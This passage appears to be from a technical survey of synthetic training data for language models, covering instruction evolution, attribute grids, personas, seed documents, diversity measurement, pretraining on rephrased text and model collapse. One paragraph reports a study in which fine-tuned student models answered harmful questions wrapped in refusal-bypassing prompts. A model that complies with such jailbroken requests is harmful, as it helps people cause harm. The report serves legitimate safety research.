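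These prompts are all identical, which could lead to the near-total repetition that Singh and colleagues found with one-at-a-time requests. Developers usually train a chat model on the answers and not on the users' messages, which may help because tuning would then do less to narrow the model's predictions of what a user will ask. But the method can only reproduce the mixture of requests that the model predicts. A developer who needs questions about a rare subject has to add a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that names it, and variety within that subject again depends on the model. Magpie also requires control over the raw markers, which many commercial services don't allow.

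### Rewriting the seeds

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which has a model rewrite existing instructions over several rounds. In each round, the program picks one of six rewriting prompts at random for each instruction. Five make the instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning, or adding material such as a table or code. The constraint prompt tells ChatGPT to make the instruction "a bit harder to handle" for AI systems by adding a requirement in no more than 10 to 20 extra words. "Write a poem about the sea" might become "Write a poem about the sea in eight lines, without naming any colour". The sixth prompt asks for a completely new instruction from the same domain, similar in length and difficulty but rarer.

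Four rounds turned the 52,000 Alpaca instructions into 250,000. The program retried an instruction if ChatGPT judged the new version equivalent to the old one, or if the answer was short and contained the word "sorry". The second rule was meant to catch instructions that were too hard, but it also screened out subjects that ChatGPT declines to discuss.

The researchers trained a model on 70,000 of the evolved instructions and compared it with Vicuna, which was trained on 70,000 conversations between real users and ChatGPT. Human raters preferred the researchers' model by 12.4 percentage points on the researchers' own test and by 3.8 on Vicuna's. This shows that harder instructions are useful, but the only evidence that they are more varied is a plot in which they look more spread out than the others.

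The procedure limits how far the instructions can move from the seeds. Only one of the six rewriting prompts produces a new task, and an instruction has a $(5/6)^4$, or 48%, chance of never getting that prompt in four rounds. The new task also has to stay in the same domain as the old one. A subject missing from the 52,000 seeds is therefore likely to be missing from the 250,000 instructions.

The rewriting prompts also have to suit the field. Stricter limits on running time make a programming task harder but don't apply to a casual conversation, so experts had to write new rules for each field. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) gives that job to the model, which lists ways to make an instruction more complex, plans a rewrite, carries it out and reviews the result. This saves work but removes one of the ways people added their own ideas.

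### Random words and attribute grids

For *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) wanted millions of short stories in a small child's vocabulary. Plain requests produced very repetitive stories, even at a high temperature. Eldan and Li therefore compiled a list of about 1,500 simple words and had a program draw a verb, a noun and an adjective for each story. A typical prompt was for a story in words that a three-year-old would understand, including "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", with some dialogue and a bad ending.

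If the list contained 500 words of each type, there would be 500 × 500 × 500 = 125 million combinations. In a dataset of 50,000 stories, each word would be required in about 100. The program picks the words at random, so words the model would hardly ever choose are certain to appear. Textbook-style pretraining data uses similar methods. However, the words don't determine the plot, and a model can fit thunder and decorations into the same story about a frightened child who learns to be brave. Eldan and Li also added features such as a bad ending, a twist or a moral to vary the plots.

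AttrPrompt, from *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023), extends the idea to combinations of attributes. The researchers wanted labelled texts, such as news articles sorted by topic. ChatGPT suggested attributes and possible values, and people chose among the suggestions. The program then drew one value for each attribute, so a prompt might be for a news article of 100 to 200 words about tennis, focused on an injury, set in Kenya and written in the style of an interview.

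Suppose there are 25 topics with 10 subtopics each, 8 locations, 5 styles and 4 lengths. Each topic then has 10 × 8 × 5 × 4 = 1,600 combinations, which makes 40,000 prompts. The lists behind them contain only 292 entries (25 topics, 250 subtopics and 17 other values). Adding six possible tones would raise the number of prompts to 240,000, but there would still be only 250 subtopics. The number of prompts is therefore a poor guide to how many subjects the dataset covers.

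Yu, Zhuang and colleagues found that classifiers trained on data from such a grid did as well as those trained on data from plain prompts, and the ChatGPT queries cost only 5% as much. The data from plain prompts was also skewed towards certain regions of the world, which a list of locations corrects directly. The method suits models that can describe a distribution better than they can sample from it.

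### Personas

Ge and colleagues replaced the grid with Persona Hub, a collection of short descriptions of people. They showed a language model web pages and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. A guideline on giving injections to children, for example, led to a paediatric nurse. The model then suggested people close to that person, such as a patient or a medical supplier, then people close to them, and so on for six rounds. This step added people who leave few traces on the web, such as children and beggars. After removing near-duplicates, Ge and colleagues had 1,015,863,523 personas.

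Adding a persona to a prompt takes a single line, such as "Create a challenging math problem with the following persona: a chemical kinetics researcher". GPT-4 wrote 1.09 million problems from as many personas, and GPT-4o solved them. Two experts found 7 invalid problems in a sample of 200. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.07 million of the problems scored 64.9% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, while the developer's tuned version of the same model scored 49.6%. But Ge and colleagues didn't train a model on a million problems written without personas, so the result doesn't show how much the personas contributed.

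Ge and colleagues tested variety by giving GPT-4o and an older model pairs of very similar personas, with a cosine similarity of 0.9, and comparing the resulting problems. Most pairs of problems had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.75. They took this as a sign that the data would stay diverse even at a billion examples. But with the same embedding model, Zhu and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.427 between school problems that GPT-4o wrote without a persona. The problems were of different kinds, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but 0.6 to 0.75 is not low. The result for similar personas matters because a collection of a billion inevitably contains many that are close to one another.

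Personas can also direct a dataset towards a particular population. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project to generate pretraining text in Indian languages, used Persona Hub to produce 164.3 million personas with an Indian background. It also created 50,000 personas in Indian languages from local web documents. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* contains six million invented Americans whose traits follow census and labour statistics. These statistics tie the personas to a real population, which Persona Hub does not do, but the generated texts may still differ from what such people would write.

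### Surface detail or different problems?

Critics suspect that personas and attributes change only the names and settings in a text, not the underlying task. Examples from Ge and colleagues partly support this. When they requested a geometry problem with a linguist as the persona, they got one about eight people spaced evenly around a conference table, and the linguist's profession had no effect on the mathematics. But a chemical kinetics researcher led to a problem about how long a substance takes to decay to a quarter of its concentration, which requires exponential functions, and a professor of group theory led to proofs about groups. A persona seems to change the mathematics when the person's work involves mathematics of its own. It has less influence when the prompt already fixes the topic. Problems became more alike when Ge and colleagues required all of them to be about finance and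 probability.

Zhu and colleagues used personas with GPT-4o to generate school mathematics problems, in which the mathematics can't vary much. Mean similarity fell from 0.427 to 0.308, about the level of the base model, but they attributed this mostly to "flavor text" rather than the problems' content. A student model trained on the persona problems reached 24%, compared with 22% without personas and 33% with BARE, which drafts problems with a smaller base model and refines them with GPT-4o. The comparison with BARE isn't fair, because nobody refined the persona problems, and refinement alone had produced large gains even on repetitive drafts. The gain of only two points over GPT-4o without personas is better evidence that the extra variety was superficial.

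In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) compared two sets of persona-based instructions with two sets written by people. The persona sets were more repetitive, with compression ratios of 2.84 and 3.20, against 2.47 and 2.58 for the human sets. They were also more repetitive on the other four measures. Personas may still be useful, since instructions generated without them might be even more repetitive.

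They also had models answer 100 creative-writing prompts with and without personas. For DeepSeek-V3, a large model, the compression ratio was 2.36 without a persona, 2.27 with a detailed one and 2.30 with a shortened one, such as "a PR manager" with no mention of specialities. Limiting answer length without a persona lowered the ratio to 2.29, nearly as much as adding a detailed persona. Answers to the same prompt with detailed and shortened personas had an average similarity of 0.79, and similarity tended to be higher for longer prompts. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that a detailed prompt overrides the persona. But Persona Hub uses personas to vary the answers to a single repeated request, and these scores don't measure that effect because each covered answers to 100 different prompts.

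Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Privasis*, ran a more direct test by removing some of the attributes from a working pipeline. They generated 1.4 million fictional private documents, such as medical notes, legal letters and text messages, without using real ones as seeds. For each document, the program drew a first name from a public database, and the model filled in a profile with an ethnicity, a nationality and an event in the person's life. The model then listed possible record types, such as a billing statement for psychotherapy, and the program picked one at random. The model and program chose a background situation and a format in the same way, and the model wrote a draft from the profile, record type, situation and format.

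Up to three rounds of revision followed. A judge model compared each revised draft with the current one for realism and specific detail. Repeated revision on this basis made the documents more alike, so Kim and colleagues added a second term to the acceptance score:

$$S=\alpha\cdot\text{judge's score}+\beta\cdot\big(\text{Vendi}(P\cup\{x'\})-\text{Vendi}(P\cup\{x\})\big).$$

Here $x$ is the current draft, $x'$ is the revised one, $P$ is a random sample of finished documents, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The program accepts the revision if $S$ is above 0.5. The program can therefore reject a revision that makes the draft more realistic but also more like the other documents. Kim and colleagues measured what each part contributed on sets of 500 documents.

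| Pipeline | Distinct two-word runs | Mean similarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.890 | 0.322 | 57.3 |
| Without revision | 0.885 | 0.324 | 53.2 |
| Without the diversity term | 0.863 | 0.354 | 50.1 |
| Without record type and format | 0.905 | 0.408 | 39.4 |

Removing the record type and format lowered the Vendi score by almost a third, even though the profiles still varied and the diversity term was still active. The share of distinct two-word runs rose, so a check on wording would have missed the loss. Each result comes from a single set of 500, without error estimates, but the drop is large. It suggests that the objection to surface detail holds for names and biographies, which changed the words, but not for the kind of document, which changed what the text was about.

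For the profiles, Kim and colleagues drew ages, income classes and blood types at random, and these came out evenly distributed. The model chose the ethnicities, and it underrepresented East Asian and Latin American people. An even distribution isn't realistic either, since some blood types are far more common than others. A program can guarantee variety, but it needs population statistics to match a real population.

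### Human documents and code as seeds

A document supplies a subject and many details that no attribute list would contain. Instruction backtranslation, from *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), uses human text as the answer and has a model write the matching instruction. Li, Yu and colleagues trained a LLaMA model on 3,200 human-written pairs to predict the instruction from the answer, then applied it to about 500,000 passages from web pages. For a passage on pruning roses, the model might write "How should I prune my roses in winter?" Another model, trained on the original pairs, rated each new pair from 1 to 5, and the top-rated ones became training data.

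People wrote the answers, so the variety of the answers doesn't depend on the generator. A model wrote the instructions, however, and they may all be of the same general kind. The collection also leaves out requests that no web page answers, the same gap that *Neurograf v1* had to fill by other means. The rating step can narrow the data again, because only about 42,000 of the 500,000 pairs received the top rating.

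In *Magicoder*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced OSS-Instruct, which uses existing code to inspire new programming problems. They took 80,000 random snippets, each one to 15 lines long, from public code. For each snippet, they prompted GPT-3.5 to write a good programming problem inspired by it and then solve the problem. A few lines that open a network connection might lead to a problem about retrying failed downloads. The snippet varies from request to request, and the model determines everything else, including the style and difficulty of the problems.

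Zhu and colleagues found indirect evidence that the snippets matter more than the wording of the prompt. They adapted the OSS-Instruct prompt to their own setting, with only three examples, and the resulting data was about as useful as data from prompting tuned models in the ordinary way. On the coding task, their best student, trained on BARE data from three examples, scored 28.1%, while a Magicoder model of similar size, built with the 80,000 snippets, scored 32.4%. The models also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the snippets.

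Different documents don't guarantee different questions, as the generator's first attempts in *Autodata* showed. *BhashaKritika* pairs each document with a persona, so that the text has a subject and a point of view. The program chooses the document either at random or for its similarity to the persona. Random choice allows more unusual combinations, such as a software engineer from Bangalore and an article on rice farming, but also more implausible ones.

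### A memory across batches

All the methods so far treat each request separately, so the model can't avoid an idea it has already used. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured the resulting repetition by requesting 200 batches of five items from GPT-5-mini. They counted an item in the last 50 batches as a near-duplicate if its cosine similarity to any item in the first 50 batches was above 0.85. The near-duplicate rate was 34% for exam questions in biology and computer science, 8.4% for creative-writing prompts and 4% for ideas for sustainable packaging.

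The method adds three steps. First, in an adaptation of *Verbalized Sampling*, the model estimates the probability that another model would have the same idea, and the program discards ideas with an estimate of 10% or more. Second, the program stores an embedding of every accepted idea and rejects any new idea whose similarity to a stored one is above 0.85. Third, the program rewrites the prompt before each batch. By batch 100, the packaging prompt listed the ten latest ideas as ones not to repeat, included a warning that there were already too many about biodegradable films and mushroom-based materials, and gave priority to neglected categories such as temperature control. In other batches, the prompt included instructions to reverse the assumptions behind recent ideas, think like someone from another industry, or obey an extreme constraint. One such constraint, that packaging must cost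 nothing to make, led to the idea of shipping containers made of compressed coffee grounds from cafés.

This is a prompt loop, but the prompt presents earlier output as something to avoid instead of a pattern to continue. A simpler version may not work. When Zhu and colleagues showed GPT-4o its earlier mathematics problems and asked for a different one, mean similarity fell only from 0.427 to 0.398, and the student's accuracy dropped to 17%.

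With all three steps, the rate of near-duplicates was zero in every test. That was practically guaranteed, because the filter rejects anything above the same threshold that defines a near-duplicate, and the filter alone also achieved zero. The rejection rate is more informative, because it measures how often the model repeated itself before filtering. Rewriting the prompt reduced it from 15.5% to 8.1% for exam questions and from 30.1% to 11.0% for packaging ideas from Claude Haiku 4.5. Lingo and Chhajer also found 17 or 18 clusters of packaging ideas in each of three runs, compared with 2, 14 and 17 with plain requests. However, this result depends on how clusters are defined. When they allowed smaller clusters, plain requests produced more.

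The model's estimates of its own originality were almost useless as a measure of typicality, with a correlation of only −0.065 with an idea's distance from the centre of the dataset. The list of neglected categories also became less useful over time, because the model invented 707 category names for 950 accepted ideas and almost every category looked neglected. The program can only list categories that the model has already named, so it can't identify a subject that the model has never raised.

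Lingo and Chhajer tried to show that the more varied data was also better for training. They trained classifiers to predict each item's category, leaving out categories with fewer than ten examples. For packaging, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 30.5% with the full method and 15.2% with plain requests. For exam questions, the full method scored 1.2%, compared with 33.2% for plain requests, because the categories were so fragmented that only 197 training examples remained. They tested each classifier on items from the same synthetic dataset it had trained on, so a classifier trained on repetitive data also had an easier test.

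## What narrow data does to the models trained on it

Repetitive data wastes money, but it doesn't necessarily make the student model worse. The clearest signs of harm so far come from school mathematics, where student models did better when trained on rewrites of more seeds and when trained on a base model's more varied drafts. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in two other tasks, using datasets of equal size that differed in diversity.

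For questions about long texts, they lowered the diversity by replacing some of the generated questions with paraphrases of others. For five-sentence stories, they gave the generator a shorter or longer list of topics. Each task had seven datasets of 30,000 examples or slightly more, and the students ranged from 124 million to 8 billion parameters. They scored each student by its loss on human-written examples. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a low loss means the student predicts human text well.

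In the main experiment, loss fell as diversity rose, but students trained on generated data always did worse than students trained on human data. The generated questions were less varied than the human ones, which may explain the gap for questions. The generated stories were more varied than the human ones by distinct n-gram scores, so their gap probably came from drift away from the human stories. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human stories was 2.5 to 3.0, compared with about 0.01 for the questions. The divergence was largest for the most varied stories, so a longer list of topics increased both variety and drift. Measuring loss on human stories may also account for part of the gap, since a student that writes good stories in a different style still gets a high loss.

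More diversity didn't always help. In further runs with datasets of different sizes, the smallest model got worse as the questions became more varied, and the 1-billion-parameter model improved at first and then got worse. Zhu, Lin and colleagues suggest that small models already struggle with long texts and that varied questions make the data even harder to fit.

They also mixed human and generated examples. Replacing just 10% of the human examples with generated ones, while keeping the total fixed, raised loss in both tasks. Adding generated questions to only 2,204 human ones lowered loss, although the 1-billion-parameter model got worse again once about 80% of the data was generated. Adding generated stories to 2,000 human ones did harm, presumably because of the drift. Generated data was a poor replacement for human examples, but a useful supplement when human examples were few and the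 generated ones were similar enough to them.

The order of training can matter too. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) found that noisy generated examples diluted a small set of good ones when the student model was trained on both together. Training on the generated examples first and finishing on the good ones worked better.

### One generator or several

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, varied the number of generators instead. They took 15,000 questions that had human-written answers and had language models answer them too. One Llama model wrote all the answers in the single-source version, while four models of similar size from different companies each wrote some of them in the multi-source version. The models trained on the data were instruction-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

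To detect narrowing, they measured the perplexity of each student's answers under the original Llama model, which falls if the answers become more typical of that model. The table shows this perplexity for the 8-billion-parameter student, along with its self-preference, which is how much it favoured its own summaries of news articles over those written by people and other models.

| Answers used for training | Perplexity of the student's answers | Self-preference |
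|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.30 | 0.258 |
| Its own | 1.26 | 0.193 |
| Four models' | 1.38 | 0.159 |
| Human | 2.68 | −0.013 |

Training on several models' answers widened the output slightly, and training on human answers widened it far more. The multi-source student also predicted unseen human answers better than the single-source student and the original model did. But the 8-billion-parameter single-source student was learning from its own answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of using one source instead of four from the effect of a model training on its own output. The larger student's results depended on which single source it used. Its perplexity was 1.20 before training, 1.15 after training on its own answers, and 1.27 after training only on the smaller Llama's answers. Schaffelder and Gatt accept that they can't separate the effect of variety from other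 differences between the sources, such as the human answers being only a third as long as the generated ones.

A model can sometimes gain more from its own output than from the same amount of text by other models. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) found this with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters. This suggests that a synthetic dataset's usefulness depends on how well it suits the model trained on it, as well as on its variety.

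Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless. Schaffelder and Gatt asked the students harmful questions wrapped in prompts designed to get around refusals, and a judge model rated the answers for harmfulness and quality. Students trained on human answers often complied but wrote poor answers, while those trained on generated answers complied and wrote well, which is more dangerous. Among the smaller student's answers that rated high on both scales, 36% came from the single-source version, one of four versions tested.

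With the larger student, the effect of variety depended on the size of the generators. Training on a single source became less risky as the generator grew from small to medium, while training on several sources became riskier with larger generators. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that several large models refuse in conflicting ways, leaving the student without a consistent policy, but they didn't test this. Their judge was itself a Llama model, and no humans checked its ratings.

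Multi-source data also reduced the larger student's self-preference somewhat more than single-source data did. It had much less effect on the student's broader preference for machine-written summaries over human ones, which was 0.620 before training and still about 0.61 after training on answers from several medium or large models. Training on human answers lowered it only to 0.498.

### Textbooks written by models

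Gaps in the data could do more damage in pretraining than in fine-tuning, because the student model has not already learned from human text. The best-known early attempt to pretrain on generated text was Microsoft's phi series of small models. *It's All Training* (2026) recounts that phi-1.5 was trained mostly on synthetic textbooks and matched the scores of much larger models. But its reliance on one kind of text left it open to narrowing, and later versions added selected web pages back into the training data.

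In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) describe a 14-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of about 40% synthetic text and another 15% rewritten web text. To keep the synthetic text varied, they built 50 types of dataset, each with its own prompts and its own seeds, which came from web pages, books and code. Phi-4 scored 80.4 on competition mathematics, above the 74.6 of its teacher, GPT-4o. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored only 3.0, compared with 39.4 for GPT-4o and 7.6 for the earlier Phi-3. Factual knowledge consists largely of rare details, which a textbook on general principles leaves out. Small models also have less room for facts, but that doesn't explain the drop from Phi-3, which was the same size.

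Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024), in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, directly tested whether diversity in textbook-style data affects pretraining. They extracted 620,000 topics from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write 10, 20 or 30 passages on each of 100,000 or 300,000 of them. They measured diversity by having a language model sort ten texts at a time into groups, then dividing the number of groups by the number of texts per group. Ten unrelated texts score 10 / 1 = 10, and five pairs of related texts score 5 / 2 = 2.5. They then trained models with 350 million or 1.4 billion parameters on a mixture of this data and human text.

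Student models generally did better on benchmarks when the diversity score of their training data was higher. More topics helped, but too many passages per topic could hurt. When Chen and colleagues tested the smaller student straight after pretraining, the gains soon levelled off as diversity increased, but greater diversity still helped after fine-tuning. Testing only the pretrained model may therefore understate the harm from narrow data. However, some of the more diverse datasets came from a stronger generator, so their quality was probably higher too.

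### Rewriting a document or starting from a keyword

The main alternative to textbooks is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites an existing web page, for example as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. Both methods start from human material, but they take very different amounts from it. If $X$ is the seed and $Y$ the generated text, then

$$H(Y)=I(X;Y)+H(Y\mid X).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the output, a measure of its variety in bits. The first term on the right is the variety that comes from the seed, and the second is what the generator adds once the seed is fixed. The first term can't exceed the entropy of the seed, so a topic from a list of 620,000 contributes at most $\log_2 620{,}000$, or about 19 bits. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a model that encodes ordinary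 web text at about 0.83 bits per character, so a page of 3,000 characters can contribute up to about 2,500 bits. When the seed is a keyword, nearly all the variety must come from the generator, and tuned generators add little.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) includes examples that show the difference between rewriting a source text and generating a textbook from it. An article rewritten from a page advertising a part for a 1978–1989 Porsche kept the model years, the 35% larger cooling area, the two finishes and the two-week wait. To make a textbook, the generator turned a source text into a ten-chapter outline, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. A text about a baseball team's spring training produced chapter headings on facilities, injuries and the team's future. Any detail missing from the outline was lost, and the generator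 had to fill the chapters with typical material.

Rephrasing also replaces thousands of human styles with one or two, and it introduces errors. The Porsche page said that the part "bolts in stock location", but the question-and-answer version mistook the verb for a noun and asked where "the bolts for the cooler" would go. Rewrites are often shorter too. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), they averaged 708 tokens, while documents in the source collection averaged 1,243.

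### A comparison with over 1,000 models

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. The human training text was unfiltered CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produced three kinds of synthetic text: encyclopedia-style rewrites, question-and-answer rewrites and textbooks. The researchers then measured the models' loss on human text from 14 varied collections, including patents, film subtitles and novels, and on Wikipedia articles.

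| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewrites only | No faster |
| One third rewrites, two thirds web text | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less data at large budgets |
| Textbooks only | Notably higher loss |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web text | Higher loss |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web text | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |

The saving of 5 to 10 times is large in terms of data but may be modest in terms of loss. For models of a fixed size, Kang and colleagues fitted the curve

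$$L(D)=\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $E$ is the loss that no amount of data would remove, and $B$ and $\beta$ describe how quickly the rest shrinks. Suppose that $\beta=0.3$ and the removable part is 0.3 after 100 billion tokens. Lowering it to 0.2 would take $1.5^{1/0.3}$, or about 3.9, times as much text. The curves predicted the results at 200 billion tokens to within 0.41%, but Kang and colleagues also extended them to 8 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as in any of their runs.

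A finer search found that the best share of encyclopedia-style rewrites was about 30%. The best share of question-and-answer rewrites fell from about 50% towards 30% as the models and datasets grew. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and higher in large ones. Kang and colleagues conclude that textbook mixtures show the patterns that theories of model collapse predict. That conclusion is harsher than their results suggest, because the mixture with one third textbooks eventually beat web text alone, although its advantage seemed to shrink in larger models.

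Rephrasing might show a smaller gain if the baseline were filtered. Unfiltered web pages contain menus, advertisements and broken text, and rephrasing removes much of this. Some of the gain could therefore come from cleaning, which a filter can do with less compute.

Variety of vocabulary explained little of the difference between the models. The synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than the web text, and the web text's word frequencies were closer to those of the test collections, but the web text didn't produce the best models. However, an average loss is insensitive to rare material. If a subject makes up one token in 10,000 and a student's loss on it rises by a full point, the average rises by only 0.0001. The experiment is good evidence that one round of rephrasing doesn't harm a model's general ability, but it could easily have missed worse performance on rare subjects.

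### Pretraining studies from 2026

Later researchers compared rephrased text with stronger baselines. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had small models rewrite web pages in four formats and trained student models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. A student trained on DCLM, a carefully filtered web collection, averaged 13.77 over twelve benchmarks.

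| Format | Rewrites only | Half rewrites, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Every rewrite format did better with web text mixed in, and every mixture beat DCLM, so rewriting does more than clean up bad pages. The web text mainly restored performance on tests of everyday common sense, such as choosing a plausible end to a story. Rewrites helped most with factual questions and reading comprehension, where the tests also have a format similar to the rewrites.

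The choice of web text matters too. In *DataOrchestra* (2026), two earlier rewriting methods produced poor models when their output was used alone. Adding an equal amount of web text helped reliably only when a classifier had selected the best of both the web text and the rewritten text. A third method, which kept good passages unchanged and rewrote the rest, did better than any of these mixtures.

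Roberts and colleagues counted the computation used for the rewrites as part of the training budget. For general web text, the best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at their smallest budget to 32% at one over 3,000 times larger. At the larger budget, the model trained with 32% rewrites had a lower loss than those trained with none, 50% or 100%. It also outperformed, on 10 of 16 kinds of text, the model that wrote the rewrites, so the generator's performance didn't limit the student's.

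The rewrites even improved the student's predictions of text unlike them, such as posts on Twitter and 4chan, though they may not have contained such material. The human text was a selection of educational web pages, but the generator had trained on a broader collection, and information from it could have reached the student through the rewrites.

A second experiment ruled out that possibility. The only human text was a fixed set of 5 billion tokens, and the generator was a model of the student's size that had trained on nothing else. Students trained with its rewrites still did better than the best students trained on the human text alone, at every size up to 3 billion parameters. No new facts could have entered, so the benefit must have come from seeing the same content in different forms. Repeating the human text instead made the largest student's loss worse after three passes.

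The best share of synthetic text varies between studies. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), it was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion, but 25% was the highest share tested for the larger model. Niklaus and colleagues found the best benchmark scores at 60% to 80%. Their benchmarks reward clear facts and question formats, whereas Kang and colleagues and Roberts and colleagues mostly measured how well student models predict many kinds of human text, which penalises a loss of variety more.

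Developers already work at these proportions. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion generated tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text, produced for a pretraining programme whose largest mixture has 20 trillion tokens. The report doesn't compare the results with those of a model trained without the generated tokens.

PleIAs, a French developer, went further and used only synthetic text. *It's All Training* describes a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens built mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. In an early version of the method, one large model followed rotating instructions and produced a narrow range of questions, so the developers trained a separate model to write questions and had a program vary six properties, such as difficulty, style and the type of user. A model with 600 million parameters trained on this corpus beat two otherwise identical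 models trained on human text by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests. But it lagged well behind comparable open models on tests of broad knowledge, which the developers blame on the limited set of seeds.

When Niklaus and colleagues tested the same corpus, the model they trained on it scored 10.03, well below the 13.77 for filtered web text. They trained on far fewer tokens than PleIAs and used different tests, and the PleIAs corpus includes the question formats and reasoning steps that its developers tested. In the PleIAs comparison, the two models trained on human text still scored at chance level on one major benchmark after extra training, so part of the synthetic-data model's lead may come from exposure to test formats in its training data.

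### When narrower data is better

A model that only has to solve equations doesn't need training data on unrelated subjects. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, conclude that quality matters most for tasks similar to the training data and diversity for tasks unlike it. This fits the results of Roberts and colleagues, where the best share of rewrites was 100% for mathematics and code but 32% for general text. However, their generator had trained on large collections of mathematics and code, while the human text contained little of either, so the rewrites probably helped by passing on the generator's knowledge as well as by focusing the data on the task.

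Uniform data can do harm even within a narrow task. Niklaus and colleagues compared mathematics problems written by two models of the same size. Qwen 3 followed the required format in all of 1,000 sampled outputs, while SmolLM2 included a complete solution in only 68%. Yet across the four formats, student models trained on SmolLM2's data averaged 16.55, against 14.49 for those trained on Qwen 3's. In a larger sample of 10,000, over three quarters of Qwen 3's outputs began with the same word, and they think this repetition made the data less useful. But SmolLM2's own tuning had included rewriting tasks, and most of its advantage came from reading comprehension, so variety may not be the whole explanation.

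The kind of variety also matters. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes global diversity, which is coverage of the whole subject, from local diversity, which is variation within one part of it. Combining the two gave the best results. On one specialised cybersecurity task, local diversity alone made student models clearly worse when the dataset was small. More complex examples raised accuracy by 10% in one comparison, but they helped only where the teacher model could answer them reliably.

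Filtering for variety can also leave too little data. When Lingo and Chhajer relaxed their similarity limit to 0.90, more exam questions passed the filter, and the classifier that had failed for lack of examples improved from 1.2% to 44.9%.

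## The view that training on generated data erodes the original distribution

A student model trained on narrow data has gaps, but the next student can still learn from the original human data. The gaps become permanent if the student generates the next training set and nobody keeps the old one. In *The Curse of Recursion*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) expect something like this to happen to the web, and they call the result model collapse. Developers train language models on web pages, and language models generate more and more of those pages, so future models may learn largely from the output of earlier ones. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024).

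Researchers distinguish two stages of model collapse. In early model collapse, a model starts to lose information about the tails of the original distribution. In late model collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less.

The *Nature* version lists three sources of error. Statistical error arises because every dataset is finite and can miss things by chance. Expressivity error arises when a model can't represent the true distribution, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks. Approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best model even with unlimited data. Shumailov and colleagues consider statistical error the main one because it adds new inaccuracies in every generation. By contrast, the bell curve merges the two peaks only in the first fit, and with infinite samples each later curve could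 match the previous one perfectly.

### How a rare subject disappears

Suppose that a model reproduces the proportions of its training data exactly, and that its output replaces the old dataset in each generation. If a subject has probability $q$ and the new dataset has $M$ texts, the subject is missing from all of them with probability

$$(1-q)^M.$$

When $q=1/M$, this is about $1/e$, or 37%, as in the earlier example with 1,000 texts, and no later model can bring the subject back.

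A subject that survives one generation may have a smaller share than before, and the next dataset is drawn from that new share, so the risk of disappearing accumulates. Let $a_t$ be the probability that a subject with one expected example has disappeared after $t$ generations. The number of examples in the first dataset roughly follows a Poisson distribution, and each example starts its own line of copies, so $a_{t+1}=e^{a_t-1}$ with $a_0=0$. A subject with ten expected examples behaves like ten subjects with one expected example each, so the probability that it has disappeared is $a_t^{10}$.

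| Expected examples in the first dataset | Gone after 1 generation | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 53% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 4% | 18% |

The average share of the subject never changes. In the 16% of cases where the rarer subject survives ten generations, it is on average about six times as common as it was at the start.

Shumailov and colleagues show that this process can stop only when all the texts in a dataset are identical, and that a text's chance of being the last one left equals its share of the original dataset. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a simple statistical language model, which always collapsed when it trained on only generated data.

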